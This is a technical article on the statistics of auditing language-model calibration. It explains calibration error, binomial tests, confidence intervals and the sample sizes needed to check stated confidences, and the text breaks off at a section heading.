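# How many examples a calibration audit of a language model needs

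## What does a calibration audit measure?

A language model can attach to each of its answers a probability that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a model is calibrated, 90% of the answers it marks 90% sure are right, and the same holds at every other percentage. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to meteorologists of the early 1900s, who proposed stating forecasts as probabilities and comparing them with the weather that followed. A calibration audit makes the same comparison for a language model, on a sample of questions whose correct answers the auditor knows.

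If a model marks 100 answers "99% sure" and one is wrong, its observed accuracy matches its stated confidence. This rules out gross overconfidence, but not smaller discrepancies. A model with a true accuracy of 90% on such answers would make at most one error in 100 only about three times in 10,000, provided its errors are independent. A model with a true accuracy of 97%, which makes three times as many errors as its confidence implies, would make at most one error in about one batch in five. A model with a true accuracy of 99.8%, which is underconfident, would still make at least one error in 18% of batches. The result provides no information about calibration on answers the model marked 80% or 95%.

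### The gap, the curve and the average

A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is right, either in words or through its output probabilities. The calibration gap at a given stated confidence is accuracy minus stated confidence. If a model is right on 95% of the answers to which it assigns 99% confidence, the gap is −4 percentage points, and the minus sign means overconfidence. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a mathematical study of the limits of such audits, uses this convention. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts accuracy from stated confidence, so a positive gap in that paper means overconfidence.

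True accuracy as a function of stated confidence is the reliability curve. For a perfectly calibrated model it is the diagonal, and the calibration gap is the vertical distance from the diagonal to the curve. The curve describes the whole population of answers that the model would give to questions of the audited kind. An auditor only ever has an estimate of it, whose plot is a reliability diagram. (Weather forecasters add consistency bars, which mark where the points would usually fall if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.)

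The true calibration error reduces the curve to one number:

$$\text{true calibration error} = E\,\big|\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence}) - \text{confidence}\,\big|$$

P(right | confidence) is the height of the reliability curve at a given stated confidence. Subtracting the confidence gives the calibration gap, the vertical bars drop its sign, and E averages over all answers, so confidences the model states often count for more. Dropping the sign keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. For example, if a model marks half its answers 99% and gets 95% of them right, and marks the other half 70% and gets 74% right, its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 84.5%. Comparing those averages would show no error, but the true calibration error is 4 points. Squaring the gaps instead gives the squared calibration error, which penalises large gaps more and is easier to correct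 for noise.

No finite sample shows the true calibration error directly. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single answer is either right or wrong, never 99% right, so researchers usually approximate the error by grouping answers of similar confidence into bins and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This approximation, the binned expected calibration error (ECE), is biased upward. Many papers use "expected calibration error" for both the true error and the binned approximation, which makes it easy to mistake a feature of the sample for a feature of the model.

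Calibration is also distinct from accuracy and informativeness. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. It is common for a model's stated confidence to be informative but poorly calibrated. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to give an integer probability from 1 to 100 with each answer. Higher probabilities generally went with higher accuracy, but on a set of exam questions with images, all eight models tested were overconfident on average, one by 59.6 points.

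ffrench-Constant and colleagues go further and report that the most accurate of 15 models on their 200 private questions was not the best calibrated. The evidence for that is thinner than it sounds. They rank models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and this score improves with a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones as well as with calibration. Moreover, the two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103.

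An audit result also depends on which questions the audit uses. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated model on text-only exam questions, but on questions with images its average confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, an auditor with access to these probabilities can rescale those of the tokens A, B, C and D to add up to one. The auditor then takes the most probable option as the model's answer and its rescaled probability as the model's stated confidence. This confidence is a continuous value, so it might be 0.9312 on one question and 0.9307 on the next. Many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, and outside multiple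 choice these are harder to interpret because the probability of a sentence depends on its fluency as well as its truth.

The alternative is to prompt the model to state its confidence, either as a number such as "95%" or as a hedge such as "probably" that someone then has to translate into a number. Numbers obtained this way cluster on a few round values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) put three question sets to six models and asked for confidence as an integer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, a calibration gap of −21 points. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those answers, a gap of −10 points.

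Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared sources of confidence across 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers (which can only change in steps of 10%), hedging words, and verbal percentages. Some models stated less than 25% confidence in the answer they chose from four options, although the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean verbal confidence was 25 to 60 points above mean token-probability confidence on the same answers, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Good calibration in one source is therefore no evidence that the other is well calibrated.

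The two sources also call for different statistics. When hundreds of answers share the value 95, the auditor can compare the percentage that are right with 95%. Lee and colleagues describe this procedure for confidences that take a limited set of values: an exact test at each value, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. With token probabilities, hardly any two answers share a value, so a point on the reliability curve usually has at most one graded answer, and the auditor has to include answers with nearby values. This works only if the curve is smooth. A curve that zigzagged tightly around the diagonal could be 10 points off almost everywhere and still produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers as perfect calibration, because no two graded answers would be close enough together to reveal the zigzags. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect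 miscalibration if the curve is assumed only to be continuous, so an audit of continuous confidences has to make a stronger assumption about smoothness, which an audit of a few round values doesn't need.

### Four tasks

"Is this model calibrated?" can mean at least four things, and the number of graded answers an audit needs depends heavily on which one the auditor means.

The auditor may want to detect miscalibration, meaning that the reliability curve departs from the diagonal somewhere. Lee and colleagues test perfect calibration against a calibration error of at least some chosen size. This minimum size matters because, as they acknowledge, nobody expects a real model to be perfectly calibrated. Without it, a test with enough graded answers would flag every model, most of them for gaps too small to matter.

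A narrower audit checks only whether the error rate at one stated confidence is below a set limit. For example, a company that sends out a model's "99% sure" answers without human review may want to know that no more than 2% of them are wrong. Only answers at that confidence affect the result, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy at 70% is irrelevant. The company would welcome underconfidence at 99%, because it would mean that fewer than 1% of those answers are wrong.

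Estimating the true calibration error means producing a number with a margin of error. Every part of the calibration curve contributes to that number, including confidence levels the model rarely gives. Wang treats estimation as a separate problem from detecting miscalibration, and a harder one, because an audit can show that the curve is off the diagonal with far fewer examples than it needs to estimate how far off it is on average.

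An audit may also compare two models, or one model before and after an attempt to improve it. Both estimates are uncertain, so an auditor who wants to rank the two has to test the difference itself. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports the square root of the squared calibration error for several corrected versions of one image classifier. One version had an error of 1.13%, with a plausible range from 0 to 2.37%, and another had an error of 2.04%, with a range from 0.62% to 3.00%. Only the second is demonstrably miscalibrated, because its range excludes zero. But the two ranges overlap over most of their length, so they don't establish that the first version is better calibrated.

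All four tasks need graded answers, meaning answers that someone has marked right or wrong against a trusted key. Wang gives a short proof, which considers a calibrated model and an overconfident one that produce identical answers, confidences and internal signals, and differ only in how often the answers are true. Any method that doesn't use information about which answers are true must give the same result for both models, so it must be wrong about at least one. This is a worst case. In practice, a second model that knows the subject can provide rough grades, but its errors then need checking against a key.

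### Tests, power and intervals

A statistical test starts by assuming that the claim under examination is true and asks how surprising the data would then be. If a model really is right on 99% of the answers it marks 99%, a batch of 100 contains four or more errors only 1.8% of the time. The auditor can therefore fix a rule in advance: four errors or more count as evidence of overconfidence. (A threshold of three would raise a false alarm in 7.9% of batches, above the customary limit of 5%.)

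Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size when the gap exists. It increases with the size of the gap. The four-error rule has the following power at different gap sizes.

| True accuracy of answers marked 99% | Calibration gap | Chance that 100 answers contain four or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | −1 point | 14% |
| 97% | −2 points | 35% |
| 95% | −4 points | 74% |
| 90% | −9 points | 99% |

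The model with one error in 100 passes this test. A model with a true accuracy of 97% would also pass about two times in three.

A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or a fail because it gives the range of true values consistent with the data. For one error in 100, the standard exact method gives an accuracy between 94.6% and 99.97% at the 95% level. That level describes the method's coverage, which is how often its intervals would contain the true value if the auditor repeated the audit on fresh batches, and is unrelated to the model's stated confidence.

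A 95% confidence interval can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. The textbook interval for a proportion, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, shrinks to a single point at 100% when a batch contains no errors. If the true accuracy is 99%, this happens in 37% of batches of 100, so the interval contains the true accuracy only about 63% of the time. Sun and colleagues find a related problem with the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Its intervals for calibration error contain the true value too rarely, especially when the error is small, as it would be for a good model.

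Low power is the easier problem to overlook, because a failure to detect miscalibration looks like good news. Sun and colleagues also tested four open language models on 100 business-ethics questions, using verbal confidence, and found three of them "not significantly miscalibrated", although their binned ECEs were 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%. They caution, fairly, against reading too much into binned ECE on a small sample. But it would be just as mistaken to conclude that the three models are well calibrated. The 100 answers were spread over several stated confidences, leaving fewer at each than the 100 in the table above, so the test could easily have missed real gaps of several points. Their method also assumes that confidences spread over the whole range, which verbal ones rarely do.

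A result of "no gap found" supports calibration only when the audit had high power to detect the smallest gap that would matter, and auditors have to specify that gap before grading starts. Lee and colleagues note that failing to reject perfect calibration does not mean accepting it, but they add that one may keep using the model as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. For an audit meant to protect someone, this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. It would reward a developer for grading as few answers as possible, since a smaller test set is less likely to reveal a gap.

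## How many answers are needed to check a single stated confidence, such as 95% or 99%?

Checking one stated confidence is a counting problem. The auditor collects answers that the model marked 99%, grades n of them and counts the errors. If the auditor draws the questions independently and at random, every graded answer has the same chance e of being wrong, where e is the error rate at that stated confidence. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution:

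$$P(k \text{ errors}) = \binom{n}{k}\, e^k (1-e)^{n-k}$$

The questions can vary in difficulty. If they are drawn at random from a mixture of easy and hard ones, each produces an error with the mixture's average probability, so the number of errors is still binomial. The formula fails when questions are related, such as ten about one passage, or when the answer key contains mistakes. Both problems are common in language-model data.

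### A batch with no errors

A batch of n answers contains no errors with probability (1 − e)^n. The higher the error rate, the less likely a faultless batch. The auditor can therefore look for the highest error rate that would still produce one 5% of the time:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05$$

The solution is e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e when e is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and said it applies when n is above 30. They used it on published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

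Solving for n instead gives the batch size an auditor needs. A batch with no errors supports an error rate below 5% if it has 59 answers, below 1% if it has 299, and below 0.1% if it has 2,995. The bound uses only the batch, but an auditor could combine it with earlier evidence about the model.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests, counting harmful outputs. A model that averages one harmful output per 1,000 prompts would still produce none on a 520-prompt benchmark 59.4% of the time. A result of zero on that benchmark supports only the conclusion that the rate is below 0.57%.

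Checking very reliable models takes an impractical number of answers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), two models, each answering by majority vote over eight attempts, made no errors on several question templates within a budget of 100,000 evaluations. If those evaluations were independent random draws, they would support an error rate below 0.003%. Supporting "five nines" (99.999% accuracy, or an error rate of 0.001%) would take about 300,000 answers with no errors.

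The zero-error rule also fails nearly every model that only just meets the limit. A model that is right on exactly 99% of its "99% sure" answers has only a 5% chance of getting all 299 answers in a batch right. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need an accuracy of about 99.93%, so the rule suits models that are far better than the limit.

Allowing a few errors helps but requires a larger batch. For each number of errors, the table gives the number of graded answers needed to support an error rate below the limit, with the same 5% risk of passing a model whose error rate is at the limit.

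| Errors allowed | Limit of 5% | Limit of 2% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |

In the earlier example, a company sends out "99% sure" answers without human review and tolerates an error rate of up to 2%. A perfectly calibrated model passes the zero-error test on 149 answers only 22% of the time. To raise that chance to at least 80%, the company has to grade 969 answers and allow up to 12 errors, which makes it 82%. Requiring the audit to show that the error rate is within the limit takes more answers, but it removes the incentive to grade too few.

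The last column can also be used to test for underconfidence, since it shows when accuracy on answers stated at 99% confidence is demonstrably above 99%. A model with a true accuracy of 99.8% would make two or fewer errors in 628 answers 87% of the time.

The auditor has to choose a row before grading. An auditor who finds an error in the first 299 answers, continues to 473, finds a second and continues to 628 gives the model several chances to pass, which raises the risk of a false pass above 5%. Sequential tests let the auditor check the results repeatedly, but they use different cut-offs.

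### Three intervals for an error rate

When the batch does contain errors, an interval gives the range of error rates compatible with it. There are three common ways to compute one. Here ê is the observed error rate, k/n.

The normal interval, or Wald interval, is the textbook one:

$$\hat e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}}$$

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. If a batch contains k errors, the upper limit is the error rate at which a batch of that size would contain k or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would contain k or more only 2.5% of the time.

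The Wilson interval contains every error rate e that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) pins down how this differs from the normal interval: Wilson computes the standard error from the candidate rate e, and the normal interval computes it from the observed rate. With z = 1.96, the result is

$$\frac{\hat e + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

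That small change matters most when errors are rare. If a batch has no errors, the normal interval has zero width. The Wilson calculation still allows for the variation that a true error rate of, say, 1% would produce, and at that rate a batch of 300 answers with no errors is within the ordinary range.

| Errors seen | Normal interval for the error rate | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
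| 1 of 100 | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.18% to 5.45% | 0.03% to 5.45% |
| 5 of 500 | 0.13% to 1.87% | 0.43% to 2.32% | 0.33% to 2.32% |

If 300 answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.22% by the exact two-sided 95% interval and just under 1% by the zero-error rule. The limits differ because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side, while an auditor who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side.

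Near 100% accuracy, the normal interval is also unreliable for batches that contain errors, and its coverage doesn't improve steadily with more data. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed its coverage for a true error rate of 0.5%. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time at 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time at 592. With one error in n observations, the interval's upper limit is about 2.96/n, which falls from just above 0.5% to just below it between 591 and 592, so every batch with a single error then yields an interval that misses the true rate. For a model that is right on 99% of its answers, the same drop comes between 295 and 296 graded answers.

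Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the intervals on simulated language-model evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval.) With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval covered the model's true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulation drew that accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%, so the figure mostly reflects models whose accuracy was far from 99%. The paper's title limits its warning to evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. That threshold is too low for an audit of high stated confidences, as the fall in coverage at 592 observations shows.

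Both groups recommend Wilson over the exact interval, which they consider needlessly wide. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) likewise notes that the exact interval's coverage is above its nominal level for almost every true proportion. The case for Wilson is weaker when the true rate is extreme. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, warn that its coverage can fall well below the nominal level for some combinations of sample size and true rate. For example, suppose a model with a true accuracy of 99.83% gives 100 answers. A single error produces a 95% Wilson interval that starts at an error rate of 0.18%, just above the true 0.17%, so the interval contains the true rate only when there are no errors, which happens 84% of the time. Wilson is a good choice for describing a result, but if someone's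 safety depends on the upper limit, the exact interval is better despite its extra width, because its coverage never falls below the nominal level.

### How many answers does it take to detect a gap?

The usual design for a test of overconfidence combines a 5% risk of a false alarm with a power of 80%.

Let e₀ be the error rate that the stated confidence implies, which is 1% for answers marked 99%, and e₁ the true error rate. If the model is calibrated, the observed error rate varies around e₀ with a standard deviation of √(e₀(1−e₀)/n). A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so that is where the auditor puts the cut-off. If the model is overconfident, the observed rate varies around e₁ instead, with a standard deviation of √(e₁(1−e₁)/n). For it to land above the cut-off 80% of the time, the cut-off has to be 0.842 of these standard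 deviations below e₁:

$$e_0 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{e_0(1-e_0)}{n}} = e_1 - 0.842\sqrt{\frac{e_1(1-e_1)}{n}}$$

Solving for n gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{e_0(1-e_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}}{e_1 - e_0}\right)^2$$

The gap is in the denominator, and the formula squares it, so small gaps are disproportionately expensive to detect.

This derivation treats the number of errors as normally distributed. When errors are rare, the true distribution has a longer upper tail, because the count can't go below zero but can run well above its mean. The auditor therefore needs a higher cut-off to keep false alarms at 5%. For a stated confidence of 99% and a true accuracy of 98%, the formula gives 793 answers, but an exact binomial test on that many answers has a power of only 72%.

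A simple correction removes most of the difference. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, adds 1 divided by the gap to the number of answers, or 100 more answers for a gap of one percentage point. The exact calculation needs a computer. For each number of answers, n, it finds the lowest error count that a calibrated model would reach at most 5% of the time, and then the power, which is the probability that the overconfident model reaches that count. Krishnamoorthy and Peng recommend starting from a small n and increasing it until the power is high enough.

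| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Normal formula | With NIST's correction | Exact test | Errors that trigger an alarm | Power stays above 80% from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 793 | 893 | 905 | 15 | 1,015 |
| 99% | 97% | 236 | 286 | 301 | 7 | 340 |
| 99% | 95% | 76 | 101 | 110 | 4 | 110 |
| 95% | 94% | 3,118 | 3,218 | about 3,200 | about 180 | about 3,350 |
| 95% | 93% | 822 | 872 | 855 | 54 | about 930 |
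| 95% | 90% | 150 | 170 | 169 | 14 | 191 |

The last row also appears in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001), which gives exact sample sizes for small cancer trials. Distinguishing a 5% response rate from a 10% one is the same statistical problem as checking a stated confidence, and it requires 169 patients and a cut-off of 14 responses.

At the conventional 80% power, an audit has a one-in-five chance of missing the gap it was designed to find. According to A'Hern's tables, raising the power to 90% in that case takes 233 answers instead of 169. Testing five stated confidences on the same model requires a stricter threshold. If the 5% risk of a false alarm is divided equally among them, each gets 1%, and the number of answers needed at 80% power rises from 169 to 267.

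### Why adding answers can reduce power

The table's last column is there because power doesn't rise steadily with the number of answers. The cut-off has to be a whole number of errors. With 905 answers marked 99%, an alarm at 15 or more errors has a false-alarm risk of 4.2% and a power of 80%. With 930 answers, a calibrated model would reach 15 errors slightly more than 5% of the time, so the cut-off has to rise to 16, and the power falls to 76%. The smallest batch size from which the power always stays above 80% is 1,015 answers.

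An example in the manual for the statistics package SAS tests whether a new flight schedule has reduced late arrivals from 30% to 20%. Power is 80.4% with 119 flights, falls to 76.2% with 122, rises to 81.2% with 123, and stays above 80% from 130 flights. The manual suggests plotting power against sample size before choosing one. This is sensible for calibration audits too, particularly when the auditor doesn't know exactly how many answers the model will mark 99%.

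The jumps also make the exact minimum look more definite than it is. A batch of 848 answers with an alarm at 14 errors has a false-alarm risk of 4.97% and a power of 79.9%, which is 0.1 percentage points below the 80% target. Reaching the target takes 57 more answers, and closing such a small gap doesn't justify the extra labeling. Any batch size from 850 to 1,000 is reasonable in this case.

### Points or proportions?

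The table contains an apparent contradiction. Detecting a one-point gap takes about 3,200 answers at a stated confidence of 95% but only 905 at 99%, which suggests that higher confidences are easier to check. Estimation follows the same pattern. Setting the half-width of the normal interval to d and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{d^2}$$

To estimate accuracy to within one percentage point, an auditor needs 1,825 answers if the true accuracy is 95% and 381 if it is 99%. Fewer answers are needed at 99% because outcomes vary less when almost all of them are the same.

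A one-point difference in accuracy matters more at 99% than at 95%. A model that states 95% confidence but is right 94% of the time makes a fifth more errors than it should, while one that states 99% but is right 98% of the time makes twice as many. An estimate of "99% accurate, plus or minus one point" is therefore compatible with anything from no errors to double the expected number.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that for rare events the margin of error should be a proportion of the rate itself. They show what goes wrong otherwise. For a true rate of 1% and a margin of four percentage points, the formula above asks for only 24 observations, and the resulting normal interval captures the true rate 21% of the time, because most batches of 24 contain no events. With a relative margin r, so that d = r × e, the formula becomes

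$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-e)}{r^2\, e}$$

The error rate is now in the denominator, and the order reverses.

| Precision wanted | True accuracy 95% | True accuracy 99% | True accuracy 99.9% | Errors the auditor should expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 percentage point | 1,825 | 381 | 39 | 91, 4 and 0.04 |
| Error rate within 50% of its value | 292 | 1,522 | 15,351 | about 15 |
| Within 25% | 1,168 | 6,085 | about 61,400 | about 61 |
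| Within 10% | 7,299 | 38,031 | about 384,000 | about 384 |

The last column resolves the contradiction. Multiplying the relative formula by e gives the expected number of errors, 1.96²(1−e)/r², which hardly depends on the error rate when that rate is small. To estimate the error rate to within half its value, an auditor needs to see about 15 errors. Errors occur on average once every 20 answers at 95% accuracy and once every 100 at 99%, so the same relative precision takes about five times as many labels at 99%.

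It takes 169 answers to detect that answers given with 95% confidence are wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, and 905 to detect that answers given with 99% confidence are wrong 2% of the time instead of 1%. In both cases, the overconfident model makes about 17 or 18 errors on average in the batch.

McGrath and Burke recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50%. A margin of 50% gives a rough estimate. For an accuracy of 99%, it puts the error rate between 0.5% and 1.5%. By their calculations, a relative margin of 40% at an error rate of 1% requires about 3,300 observations with the exact interval, compared with 2,400 with the normal interval and 2,500 with the Wilson interval.

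The right kind of precision depends on how the result will be used. The true calibration error averages gaps in percentage points, so a one-point gap counts the same at 99% as at 70%. A company that pays for each wrong answer it sends out should care about the ratio of the actual error rate to the stated one, because twice the error rate means twice the cost. High stated confidences mostly matter in cases like the company's, where people act on the answer without checking it.

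### From one stated confidence to a whole audit

All these counts refer to answers at one stated confidence. To find how many questions to ask, the auditor divides the count by the share of answers the model gives at that confidence. If the model states 99% confidence for one answer in five, getting the 905 answers needed to detect a true accuracy of 98% takes 4,525 questions on average. The share varies by chance from one set of questions to the next, so a few extra questions are useful. About 4,700 questions give a 90% chance of at least 905 usable answers.

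If only the 99% answers matter, the auditor can run the model on all 4,700 questions and grade only the roughly 940 answers that it marks 99%. When experts have to grade each answer by hand, this saves four fifths of the grading work. It doesn't reduce the work of writing new questions with trusted answer keys, because the auditor has to write all of them before knowing which ones the model will answer with 99% confidence.

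The shares that Dai and Wang report show how much the number of questions needed per answer can vary. GPT-5.2 stated 95% on 42.1% of their questions, so the 169 answers needed to detect a true accuracy of 90% would take only about 400 questions. Large overconfidence at a value the model states often takes even fewer questions to detect. By A'Hern's tables, 52 answers, or about 124 questions, are enough to detect the 10-point gap that GPT-5.2 showed.

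Refuting a stated confidence of 100% takes even fewer answers, because one error is enough. If the true accuracy is 99%, the auditor needs 161 answers for an 80% chance of seeing an error. At the 79% accuracy that Dai and Wang found for the answers Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 100%, seven answers give about the same chance. However, the verdict then depends on a single graded answer, and a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result.

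Checking a value that a model seldom uses takes many more questions. GPT-5.2 gave 21 distinct values, and the three most common made up 85.3% of its answers. The other 18 averaged about 0.8% each. Dai and Wang's three question sets contain 3,136 questions, so each of those 18 would have about 25 answers on average. At a stated confidence of 70%, 25 answers give 80% power only if the true accuracy is 45% or lower, according to A'Hern's tables. Collecting even 169 answers at such a value would take more than 20,000 questions.

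## How many are needed to tell whether a model is overconfident on average?

Checking each stated confidence separately takes many graded answers. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model's confidence is too high overall can pool all the answers, and hundreds are often enough. Pooling gives one or two numbers instead of a reliability curve.

### The mean calibration gap

Let pᵢ be the stated confidence of answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mean calibration gap is accuracy minus average stated confidence:

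$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)$$

If the model is calibrated, each outcome has a variance of pᵢ(1−pᵢ), so the standard error of the mean gap is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model gives 99% confidence for half its answers and 90% for the rest. Then p(1−p) is 0.0099 for the first half and 0.09 for the second, which averages to 0.05. With 1,000 graded answers, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points.

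The auditor needs (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.05 / 0.02² answers, or about 770, to detect two percentage points of overconfidence with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number rises to about 860 if the auditor allows for the extra variation in an overconfident model's results, as in the formula for a single stated confidence.

| Overconfidence at both 99% and 90% | Simple formula | Allowing for the extra variation |
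|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,090 | 3,270 |
| 2 points | 770 | 860 |
| 5 points | 124 | 155 |
| 10 points | 31 | 45 |

The mean gap needs no bins and no assumption about the smoothness of the reliability curve, so it works for token probabilities too.

The pooled test isn't always the most sensitive. In the example, the answers marked 90% produce nine tenths of the noise. An auditor who looked only at the answers marked 99% would need 301 of them to detect a two-point gap, or about 600 questions in total, compared with 860 for the pooled test. Looking only at the answers marked 90% would take about 1,470 of them, or 2,940 questions.

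The standard error also helps in judging whether groups differ. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a family of models for European languages, compares the mean gap across languages on the same kind of task. For the largest model, the gaps had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and sampling noise alone would produce about 1.4. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a real spread of about half a point. Differences between tasks were larger, but they were not visible in the pooled results, which had a low calibration error.

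### When gaps cancel

The mean gap averages the signed differences between accuracy and confidence, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to three quarters of its answers and 80% to the rest. It is right on 97% of the first group and 86% of the second, so it is overconfident by two points on the first and underconfident by six on the second. The mean gap is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0, but the true calibration error, which ignores the sign of each gap, is three points.

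A test of the mean gap would flag the model about 6% of the time at any sample size, barely more often than it would flag a calibrated model. Yet the answers marked 99% contain three times as many errors as they should, and an exact test on those answers alone would have 80% power with about 400 questions. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) calls measures of this kind crude for the same reason and notes that they are equivalent to a binned calibration error with a single bin.

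### Spiegelhalter's test

The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test in 1986 that weights the gaps differently. It starts from the Brier score, whose expected value for a calibrated model is the average of p(1−p). Subtracting this from the observed score and dividing by the standard error gives

$$z = \frac{\sum (y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum (1-2p_i)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

If the model is calibrated, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. When all stated confidences are above 50%, a large positive z indicates overconfidence. *Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, a documentation page for the calzone software package, reports a simulation of 10,000 calibrated datasets with 1,000 predictions each. The test gave a false alarm in 4.9% of them, close to the intended 5%. However, those predictions ranged from 0 to 1, and the normal approximation is less reliable when most confidences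 are near 99% and errors are few.

The only difference from the mean gap is that each gap is multiplied by 1−2p. This factor has a size of 0.98 at a stated confidence of 99%, 0.6 at 80% and zero at 50%, so gaps at high confidence count for more. In the example with cancelling gaps, the overconfidence at 99% outweighs the underconfidence at 80% only slightly, and the test needs about 4,700 answers for 80% power. If the answers marked 80% were right 89.8% of the time instead of 86%, the weighted gaps would cancel exactly and this test would fail too.

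The factor also changes sign at 50%. Suppose a model states 30% confidence in half its answers and 70% in the other half, and both figures are five points too high. The mean gap is −5 points, but the two halves cancel in Spiegelhalter's sum. calzone acknowledges that the test has low power when the overall frequency of the outcome has shifted, and this example is an extreme case. This weakness matters less in audits where nearly all stated confidences are above 50%.

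### Cox's intercept and slope

A second number makes it possible to separate a general shift in confidence from a tendency to exaggerate. The statistician David Cox proposed fitting a straight line in 1958, using log odds instead of probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The auditor estimates the intercept a and the slope b by logistic regression on the graded answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the model's probabilities are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021, *External validation of clinical prediction models*). A slope above 1 means they are too moderate. Fixing the slope at 1 and estimating only the intercept gives a measure closely related to the mean gap.

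The model with cancelling gaps has an intercept of 1.10 and a slope of 0.52. The low slope is the sign of the problem, and by the usual approximations a few hundred answers are enough to distinguish the slope from 1.

But a straight line can't represent every reliability curve. calzone's *COX calibration analysis* warns that a model can be overconfident at both ends of the range and underconfident in the middle, yet the fitted line can still have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. This happens, for example, when a model marks a quarter of its answers 99% and gets 97% of them right, marks half 90% and gets 92.8% right, and marks the other quarter 70% and gets 66.4% right. Its true calibration error is 2.8 points, and the fitted line wouldn't show it however many answers the audit included.

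Some language models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, often state a confidence of 100%, which has infinite log odds. To calculate the slope, the auditor has to replace 100% with a slightly lower value, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a model is right on 97% of the answers it marks 100% and on 80% of those it marks 80%. Replacing 100% with 99.5% gives a slope of 0.53, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 0.38. Auditors should choose the replacement value in advance, or test the answers marked 100% separately.

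### Four levels of calibration

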